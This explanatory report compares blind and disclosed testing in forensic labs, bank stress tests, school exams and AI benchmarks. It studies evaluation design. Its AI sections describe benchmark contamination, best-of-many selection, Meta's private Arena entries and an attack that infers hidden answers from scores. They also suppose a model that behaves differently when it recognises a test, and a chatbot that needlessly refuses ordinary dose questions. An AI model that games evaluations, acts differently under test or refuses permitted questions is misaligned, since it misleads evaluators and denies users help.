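The Houston Forensic Science Center examines blood, drugs, guns, fingerprints and other evidence, mostly for the city's police. In 2015 it began secretly adding invented cases to its own laboratories' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares these cases.

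For a drink-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's label and packs the tubes in the kit that police officers use. Staff get a fake name and date of birth from a website, a Houston address from an online map and a case number from the police department's records system. They then take the kit to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. For evidence that needs a formal request, the division submits one in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. It then warns the officer, who might otherwise tell an analyst asking about the case that it doesn't exist.

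Analysts still recognised some of the fakes. The table uses Hundl and colleagues' figures for cases completed between September 2015 and the end of 2018. It leaves out 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work.

| Type of evidence | Fake cases completed | Recognised by analysts | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
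| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Analysts recognized some fakes by small details. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff in the quality division began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers turned up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples, which came from the same source, had almost identical chemical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold one. One firearms examiner identified a fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

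The centre wants analysts to report the fakes they notice so that it can improve the disguise. An analyst who correctly reports a fake gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who reports a real case as a fake pays a dollar. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Analysts may still not report every fake they notice, so the 6% figure is a minimum.

Analysts completed all the fake cases satisfactorily. The few unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples, as when the quality division contaminated cocaine with methamphetamine and the analyst correctly reported both. But the standard was sometimes lenient. An analyst who found no fingerprints still passed if they had used the right techniques in the right order. In 51 disguised firearms cases up to June 2021, examiners gave no wrong answers, but about 40% of the time they called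 a comparison inconclusive when it had a definite answer. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, in that a failure undermines any claim to accuracy but a pass doesn't guarantee accurate work in the field.

The programme itself may also have contributed to the good results. Houston's analysts know that some cases are fake, but not which ones. In 2018 the centre aimed for a number of fakes equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. An analyst who wanted to be careful only with the fakes would have to be careful with every case to be sure of catching them. This is ideal for a laboratory, because real defendants' cases get the extra care too.

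Supplies for the fakes cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood tubes, compared with $28,000 for the labelled tests the centre bought from outside suppliers. Drugs and guns cost little because the police donate evidence they were going to destroy. Labour is probably the larger expense. Five people work on the programme alongside other duties, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme.

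Fake cases can also end up in real police records. The centre lists its staff's DNA profiles internally to keep fake cases out of CODIS, the DNA database that American police forces share. It nevertheless reported to the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) that it had accidentally uploaded two of them.

The programme is still running. The centre submitted 156 fake blood and urine cases and 72 fake drug cases in 2025, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). Its monthly target for drug cases was six by the end of that year, down from 30 in 2018. Officials from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation visited to learn about the programme after allegations of data manipulation, according to minutes from the Houston Forensic Science Center. A former Colorado analyst has since been sentenced to ten years in prison for tampering with DNA evidence,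 as Miller (2026) reports in *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA*. Disguised samples could catch an analyst who habitually takes shortcuts, because the analyst would treat the fakes like any other case, but they would be less likely to catch one who tampers with a few chosen cases.

### Careful laboratories and altered models

The laboratory studies isolate the effect of knowing about a test better than the car tests did, because the same laboratory does the same job both times. They also show that the effect doesn't require fraud. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to AI, because it comes from people briefly paying more attention when they know a sample is a test. A hosted model gives the evaluator's questions the same effort as everyone else's unless somebody has arranged otherwise or the model recognises the test, so the gap could range from zero to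 very large depending on the developer.

A laboratory's extra care is also temporary, because the best chemist goes back to other work once the labelled sample is finished. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that let its model spend more computing time on each question from an evaluator's account than on each question from a customer's. A two-account version of UL's test would expose this, and the difference between the two accounts' results would mean much the same as the difference the CDC found.

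A developer can also train the model to do well on a particular test. The model then gets the same inflated score whether the test is declared or disguised, so an evaluator who looked only for a gap between the two scores would conclude that nothing was wrong. Drug-testing laboratories can't prepare in the same way, since knowing that last month's sample contained cocaine doesn't help them analyse this month's. An AI evaluator who uses paired tests therefore needs new questions as well as a second account.

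Disguise is probably also harder to maintain in AI. Houston's analysts each saw a small part of the casework and still noticed consecutive numbers and matching samples. A developer can use a program to search months of logs for similar requests, even after the test is over. The Houston laboratory also had the police department's help with case numbers, evidence and officers' names. To disguise a test of a business product equally well, evaluators might need real customers to send the questions.

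Houston hides its tests from the analysts but not from the centre's executives, because the quality division reports to them. An AI company could use the same kind of programme to find out whether its staff apply safety checks as carefully on an ordinary day as during an audit. But the programme wouldn't stop executives who wanted a misleading score, because they would know about the tests. Only an outsider can hide a test from the whole company, as the CDC did with its 13 laboratories.

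## The Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. For years it kept the details of its scoring from the banks because it feared they would game the test. Unlike Volkswagen or the drug-testing laboratories, the banks had a strong argument that this secrecy was unfair. Their trade groups sued in December 2024, and the Federal Reserve has since published its models.

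### How the test works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors and lenders do. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a deep recession, with unemployment of at least 10%. It uses 21 models to predict each large bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters of this scenario, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The bank must then hold extra capital, called the stress capital buffer, to cover the predicted fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would drop from 12% to 9% and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%. Banks dislike a large buffer because it limits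 how much they can lend or pay out to shareholders.

The banks already knew a good deal about the test. The Federal Reserve published each year's scenario by mid-February and applied it to balance sheets from the previous 31 December, so the banks saw the scenario too late to change the balance sheets being tested. It was more secretive about the models it used to score them. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that until 2018 the Federal Reserve described these models only broadly. From 2019 it revealed more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios.

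The Federal Reserve withheld the rest to keep banks from gaming the tests. Suppose its models predict a 3% loss on a certain kind of property loan, while a bank's own analysts expect 8%. If the bank knew the 3% figure, it could move money into those loans, and its buffer would stay low while its real risk rose. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

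Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who formerly led its bank supervision, says that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the stress-test scenario. These contracts cut some banks' predicted losses by billions of dollars, but in a real recession they would have become too expensive to keep renewing. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. The example is stronger evidence that banks will game a test than it is that secrecy prevents gaming, because the models were secret at the time. The banks only had to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession.

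### What the banks objected to

The trade groups argued that the Federal Reserve was violating due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The act generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before adopting them. The groups also complained that flawed models made capital requirements swing from year to year, and that these swings raised the cost of credit.

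Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, largely agreed. Her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) criticises the programme's limited transparency, unreasonable volatility and lack of "any meaningful appeals process". The last criticism seems slightly too strong, since the Federal Reserve's proposal cites an article about an appeal that Goldman Sachs won. But a bank will struggle to show where a model went wrong if it can't see how the model works.

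Outsiders couldn't check the models. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to argue that inaccurate secret models could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places. The banking lawyer Randall Guynn warned that secrecy would eventually undermine the Federal Reserve's political legitimacy. He would allow secrecy only to encourage firms to share proprietary information or to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic. Banks gaming the tests probably wouldn't qualify as such a harm, because the damage is gradual.

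Volatility is a weaker argument for disclosure than due process. The Federal Reserve could reduce the swings in capital requirements by averaging two years of results, without disclosing its models. The due process complaint, that a bank must obey a requirement but can't read the method behind it, is harder to answer.

### When secrecy does more harm than gaming

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, weigh gaming against a less obvious harm, which is that a secret test can frighten banks away from good investments. Their argument has five steps:

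1. A regulator uses a model to decide whether a bank passes.
2. If the regulator reveals the model, the bank can choose investments that pass even though they are bad for the public.
3. If the regulator hides the model, the bank can't tell which investments will make it fail, so it may also avoid some that would be good for the public.
4. The regulator can solve this second problem by making the test easier while keeping the model secret.
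5. Some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if shortfalls in their capital aren't very costly.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. A bank is considering two kinds of new loan. Either kind will earn the bank $10 million if the bank passes the test. If the bank fails, it loses $30 million and has to withdraw the loans.

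- Sound loans are worth $20 million to the public, but there is a 30% chance that the model will fail the bank for making them.
- Risky loans cost the public $50 million on average, but there is a 20% chance that the model will miss the risk and pass the bank.

If the model is secret, the bank expects to lose money on both kinds of loan. Sound loans bring it 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −$2 million and risky loans 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −$22 million. It makes neither, so the public gains and loses nothing. If the regulator reveals the model, the bank makes whichever loans will pass. The public then gains an average of 0.7 × 20 = $14 million from sound loans and loses an average of 0.2 × 50 = $10 million from risky ones, so disclosure is better by $4 million. But if the risky loans cost the public $100 million instead of $50 million, the average loss from them is $20 million and secrecy is better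 by $6 million. The two policies are equally good for the public if that cost is $70 million.

The regulator could instead keep the model secret but relax the test, so that sound loans fail only 20% of the time. The bank would then expect to earn 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million on sound loans, so it would make them. If risky loans still usually failed, the bank would continue to avoid them, and the public would gain 0.8 × 20 = $16 million, which is more than it got from disclosure. But if the easier test also passed risky loans 80% of the time, the bank would make those too.

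Secrecy does less to restrain a bank that loses little by failing. If failure cost the bank only $2 million, risky loans would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = $0.4 million to it even with a secret model, so it would still make them. Disclosure would at least lead it to drop the loans that were bound to fail. This is presumably why Leitner and Williams favour some disclosure when banks have a high appetite for risk.

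A regulator can also reveal only part of its model, for example by warning banks about the investments that the model penalizes most. In an earlier version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2017) found that full secrecy is the wrong policy if the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics, even when it can choose the pass mark. This is probably because it can't set the right pass mark for banks it knows little about.

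### Lazear's speeding drivers

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) considers whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover, and compares the pupils to drivers. If the police can patrol only 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and drivers don't know which 10, speeding carries a 10% chance of a fine on every mile. A large enough fine makes drivers go slowly everywhere. With a small fine, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce where they are, because drivers would at least slow down on those 10 miles.

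The same reasoning applies to an exam. In a simplified version, a syllabus has N topics and the exam covers n of them. A pupil gets a reward r for each tested topic they have learned, and learning a topic takes effort c.

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the exam is secret | Topics learned if the school announces it |
|---|---|---|
| c below (n/N) × r | N | n |
| c between (n/N) × r and r | 0 | n |
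| c above r | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the exam covers 10 of 100 topics, and a pupil would study up to 20 hours for a topic that is sure to appear. If the school keeps the topics secret, each has a 10% chance of appearing, so the pupil would spend at most two hours on it. A quick pupil who needs one hour per topic learns all 100, while a slow pupil who needs five hours learns none. If the school announces the 10 topics, both pupils learn only those.

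Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004), an earlier version, adds that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for more advanced students. On this account, a secret exam can fail to motivate a pupil, but a pupil who learns too much does no harm, whereas an overly cautious bank denies somebody a loan.

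### How the Federal Reserve gave up its secrecy

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to publish its models for comment. Bowman says it did this to avoid litigation, but the trade groups sued that month anyway. In October 2025 the Fed released the models' equations, variables and coefficients. It proposed to publish this documentation each year and to seek comments each year on the scenario and any important changes to the models. Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposals, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

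The Federal Reserve argued that outside experts would help it improve the models, that banks could plan better and might lend more, and that investors could judge the banks' risks more accurately. It acknowledged that banks might crowd into assets whose risks the models understated, citing Leitner and Williams among others, but concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, points out that the Federal Reserve did not try to estimate how far gaming would lower banks' capital. This omission is serious because, according to Leitner and Williams, the right policy depends on the size of that loss.

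Barr also expected banks to object when a model overstates their losses but not when it understates them, so each round of comments would probably make the test more lenient. He calculated that proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' predicted capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The $115 billion measures the effect of more lenient models, which the Federal Reserve could have adopted in secret, so it is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure.

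Published models may also go out of date. *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025) cites the stress tests for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. Their regulator took more than five years to get its models through public comment and then never updated them, so the tests missed the growing risks. This is good evidence that public consultation can slow a regulator down, although the regulator might have failed to update secret models too.

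The Federal Reserve's proposal included two defences against gaming, both of which rely on timing:

- It would test balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that it could publish the scenario for comment after the banks' positions were already fixed. The drawback is that the test would use data three months older.
- For banks with large trading businesses, it also simulates a sudden market crash on a date of its choosing. It had always picked a date between 1 October and 1 March, and proposed to pick from a full year. A bank that sold its riskiest positions just before the test would then have to stay out of them all year.

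In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate. The banks' total capital fell less in the June test than in any year since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), but because of the freeze the result didn't change their capital requirements.

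Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Barr again cast the only vote against. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the final rules closely follow the proposals. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. As of December 2026, nobody can say how much banks will game the published models, because the Federal Reserve hasn't set new buffers since it released them.

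To keep the models secret, Barr had suggested that the Federal Reserve stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. The test would then serve only to find weaknesses, and the legal argument for publishing the models would disappear. Barr acknowledges that fixed requirements would be less tailored to each bank's risks. Banking Dive reports that the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called this approach "poor policy" and inconsistent with the law.

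### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Applying these theories to AI is an inference. Lazear's main condition is that the reward for passing, spread over everything the test might cover, exceeds the cost of improving. This probably holds for skills that customers pay for, such as programming, because a developer wants its model to be good at all of them anyway. It may not hold for safety work that brings in no revenue. Suppose an evaluator secretly picks five of 100 languages and checks whether a chatbot refuses to write phishing emails in them. If failing does the developer little harm, it might ignore the problem in every language, whereas announcing the five would at least get those fixed.

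However, Lazear assumes that preparing for an announced test involves real learning. A pupil who hears that the exam covers fractions has to learn fractions, but a developer that has the questions can train its model on the answers. This favours the SAT's approach of announcing the subjects and keeping the questions secret. Automated tests also make secrecy more effective, because an evaluator that can ask thousands of questions is like a police force with enough cars to patrol most of the road.

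In Leitner and Williams's model, secrecy does harm when failing has serious consequences and the test might penalise something good. Most outside tests of AI are voluntary and have few consequences, so for now secrecy should do less harm in AI than in banking. That would change if a regulator used a secret test to decide which models a company could sell. A developer worried about a hidden test of medical safety might make its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about the dose of a painkiller. The regulator could prevent much of this by announcing that it counts needless refusals as errors, without revealing any of its questions.

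The due-process objection also depends on the stakes. A private leaderboard can reasonably keep its scoring secret because no developer has to take part. A government that blocked a model's release under undisclosed criteria would face the same complaint as the Federal Reserve, and would need to give the developer a way to challenge mistakes. An independent reviewer who can see the questions could hear the appeal. Alternatively, the government could follow Barr's suggestion and use secret tests only to find problems, while basing penalties on published rules.

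AI evaluators could also copy the Federal Reserve's timing by publishing their questions once the developer can no longer change the model under test. This is easy with downloaded weights, but with a hosted model somebody would have to verify that the developer hadn't swapped in a different version. The evaluator would also need new questions for the next model, whereas the Federal Reserve can create a new recession scenario by changing a few numbers.

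## Leaked questions and repeated submissions in language-model benchmarks

AI developers usually compare their models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that often stay in use for years. A model's score can rise without a matching rise in ability if the questions leak into its training data, or if the developer submits many versions of the model and publishes only the best result. Hiding the questions prevents leaks, but a developer can still pick its best result if the evaluator reports every score to the developer.

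### A maths test copied into the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by causing it deliberately. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. The copies replaced ordinary text, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

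Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as models trained without it. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and the most contaminated models answered nearly every problem correctly. But they had learned almost no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the near-zero level of the uncontaminated models.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, as measured by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the reference solutions better. The researchers fitted the formula L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R)), where C is the computing power used in training and R is the number of copies. E(R), the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this formula one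 copy of the test lowers loss more than unlimited computing power would without it. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from very small models. The lower loss also did little to increase the number of correct answers until there were far more copies.

In this experiment, a hundred copies of MATH came to about 140 million tokens, or word fragments, which was 2% of the largest model's training data. A developer training on 10 trillion tokens would have to include the test about 140,000 times to reach the same share. The share matters because Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. A single copy included by accident in a huge training set therefore probably does little for the score. Deliberate training on the test is more worrying, because a developer can repeat the questions as often as it likes near the end of training, when little fresh text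 follows to weaken the effect.

The study also suggests a way to detect memorised answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut the scores of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. This is because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. An evaluator could run a test at both settings and compare the scores. However, the developer of a hosted model controls the setting and could ignore the evaluator's request.

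Schaeffer and colleagues also found a good reason to publish scoring rules. A widely used scoring program gave MATH's own reference solutions only about 70%, because it removed a marker it needed to find the final answer. The researchers could find and fix the fault because the code was public. If an evaluator's secret scoring program had the same fault, a developer would see a low score but couldn't trace it to the program.

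### New questions for an old test

Most developers don't reveal what they trained on, so outsiders have to look for traces of a test in the finished model. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how precisely 31 models predicted the text of mathematical benchmarks. Trask and colleagues summarise the result as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the models. A model that can continue a test question word for word has probably seen it before, but this doesn't show how much the leak raised its score.

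A new test of the same difficulty gives a better estimate. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made one for GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model. The researchers matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and then checked that the two tests were really alike:

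- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes.
- Two language models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, whatever their size. But the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better.

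The strongest models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models. This seems right, and it means a strong model could have memorised all of GSM8k without the comparison showing it, because the model can also solve the new problems. The leak wouldn't inflate its score on school arithmetic, but it might on questions the model can't yet solve.

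Leaked questions also can't explain the whole gap. One of the models with the largest drops was relatively bad at predicting GSM8k's text, so it probably hadn't memorised the problems. The makers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8k problems in their training data, but those models showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had saved several versions of a model during training and released the one that did best on the benchmark. Hiding the questions would not prevent either practice, and developers can likewise train on material similar to a safety test.

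Repeating the comparison today would show little, because the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k in mid-2024. A similar check on current models would need much harder questions, and experts would have to write a second, equally hard set. The new questions also wouldn't stay unseen for long, because testing closed models means sending the questions through the developers' APIs, as Zhang and colleagues had to do with GSM1k. The researchers believed that developers don't usually train on such data, but kept some extra problems back in case they were wrong.

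### The best of 27 results

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good models, each of which can answer 50% of all possible questions on a subject. An evaluator tests them on 1,000 secret questions. Each score varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the results are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average. The developer can then publish a score of about 53% without having seen the questions or improved a model.

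The table shows the average best score for different numbers of models and questions. The true ability is always 50%.

| Models entered | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 27 | 60.0% | 53.2% | 51.0% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 51.1% |

Small tests are much easier to game in this way, which is a problem for benchmarks whose questions are expensive to write. Real versions of one model would gain less than the table shows, because they tend to get the same questions right. The advantage disappears if the evaluator retests the best-scoring version on new questions, since its expected score is then 50% again.

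### Meta's private entries in Chatbot Arena

Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is LMArena's leaderboard, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Developers can't obtain the questions in advance because visitors make them up on the spot.

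In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified Meta's versions by collecting battles from the site. They found another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private versions between January and March, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions and publish only the score of the one it chose to release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome and first-hand experience of the system.

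*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which the same Cohere model was entered twice under different names to measure the benefit of repeated entries. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other developers' models ranked between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise when it publishes the better of two scores. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average.

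The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain in practice. In one place, Singh and colleagues put their simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20 versions. These figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If the points work like chess ratings, an 11-point lead means winning 52% of battles, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

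Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a false gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that takes LMArena's side, argues that a score is distorted when a version gets lucky votes but not when voters really prefer it, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck also shrinks as the released model collects new votes. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then receives 2,000 more, its combined score will be about 7 points too high on average. For developers that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It would be simpler to compute the published score from the new votes alone.

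But fresh votes don't help if a developer has selected a model that is better at winning votes than at anything else. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in the company's own tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. A developer that sees both scores learns which style of answer voters like and can use that in its next 20 versions.

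LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as its systems could handle, and that Cohere had itself tested nine since January 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first replies had missed the main point, that developers could withhold their worse scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score seems the more important change, because readers could then allow for the number of attempts.

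### What developers learn from the Arena's questions

Each private version also brought its developer more of the Arena's questions. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to the model, whereas a company whose model runs elsewhere may have to request the data and get only 20% of it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights together received 29.7%. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

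Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. By training on one month's prompts, a developer could therefore prepare a model for part of the next month's test.

Singh and colleagues tried this with three copies of a Cohere model. They gave each the same amount of extra training but varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. An OpenAI model then judged the copies against a small Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The last column shows the copies' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

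| Share of Arena data in the extra training | Battles won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the share of ArenaHard battles the model won and slightly lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings match the Arena's very closely, but that match might not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The experiment also can't distinguish gaming from useful learning, because a model trained on real people's questions may well give better answers to real people without scoring higher on MMLU.

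The Llama 4 episode is better evidence of a gap between the leaderboard and the product, because Meta released a different Maverick model from the one it had entered on LMArena. According to The Decoder (2025), the battles LMArena published show that the leaderboard version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked only 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

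Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. But Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports. To prevent this, LMArena needed to make sure that the model on its leaderboard was the one people could download, which neither secret questions nor fresh votes would have ensured.

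### Working out hidden answers from the scores

In an ordinary machine learning competition, the organiser publishes the test questions but hides the answers, and participants send in their answers as often as the rules allow. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant can exploit the scores without looking at the questions:

1. Send in many lists of random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.
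2. Keep the lists that score above 50%. Each one agrees with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of these lists give.

The small agreements add up, so with k random lists and n questions, the final list's score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For 1,000 lists and 4,000 questions, the score is about 61%. On other questions, the list would still score 50%, the same as guessing.

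An AI developer is unlikely to attack a benchmark in this way, because if it has the questions in its logs, it can pay experts to answer them. But an honest developer may do something similar by accident. Suppose it tries 200 small changes to a model, asks for a score after each one and keeps those that seem to help. Some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score only by chance on those particular questions, and the final model will combine them all. Even an enclave that hid the questions perfectly would not prevent this if the developer received a precise score every time.

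### Blum and Hardt's Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It rounds each new score it reports to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is one point and a developer's best score is 62%. If its next model gets 62.6%, the leaderboard still shows 62%. If the one after that gets 63.4%, the leaderboard shows 63%.

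This works because developers learn very little from the scores. With a margin of five points, the reported score can change at most 21 times between 0% and 100%, however many models the developer enters. The attack with random lists fails because almost no list beats the previous best by enough to produce a new score.

The proof uses error rates, so lower is better. Let n be the number of questions, t the number of entries so far, η the margin and R the error rate on the leaderboard. The probability that R differs from the best entry's true error rate by more than ε + η is at most

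exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1).

The first term in the exponent reflects the usual benefit of having more questions. The second reflects the accuracy lost by letting participants react to their scores, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. With a well-chosen margin, the error after k entries is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises this bound by about a tenth. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can cause grows with √k, so the same increase in entries would make it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can keep the error below the order of √(ln(k)/n).

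The guarantee is too weak to be much use for a typical AI benchmark. For 27 entries and 1,000 questions, the formula limits the error in the reported score only to about 31 points with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. Getting within 3 points would take about a million questions. But the formula covers the worst possible behaviour by participants, and the Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulated attacks on 4,000 answers. Its error was small, while the ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every entry.

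In the example of the 27 equal models, a Ladder with a five-point margin would usually keep showing the first model's result through all 27 submissions, because the best of the others would score only about 3 points above the true 50%. This works only if the evaluator treats all 27 as entries from one developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a developer entered 27 models under 27 names, the evaluator could therefore need about 27 times as many questions for the same guarantee.

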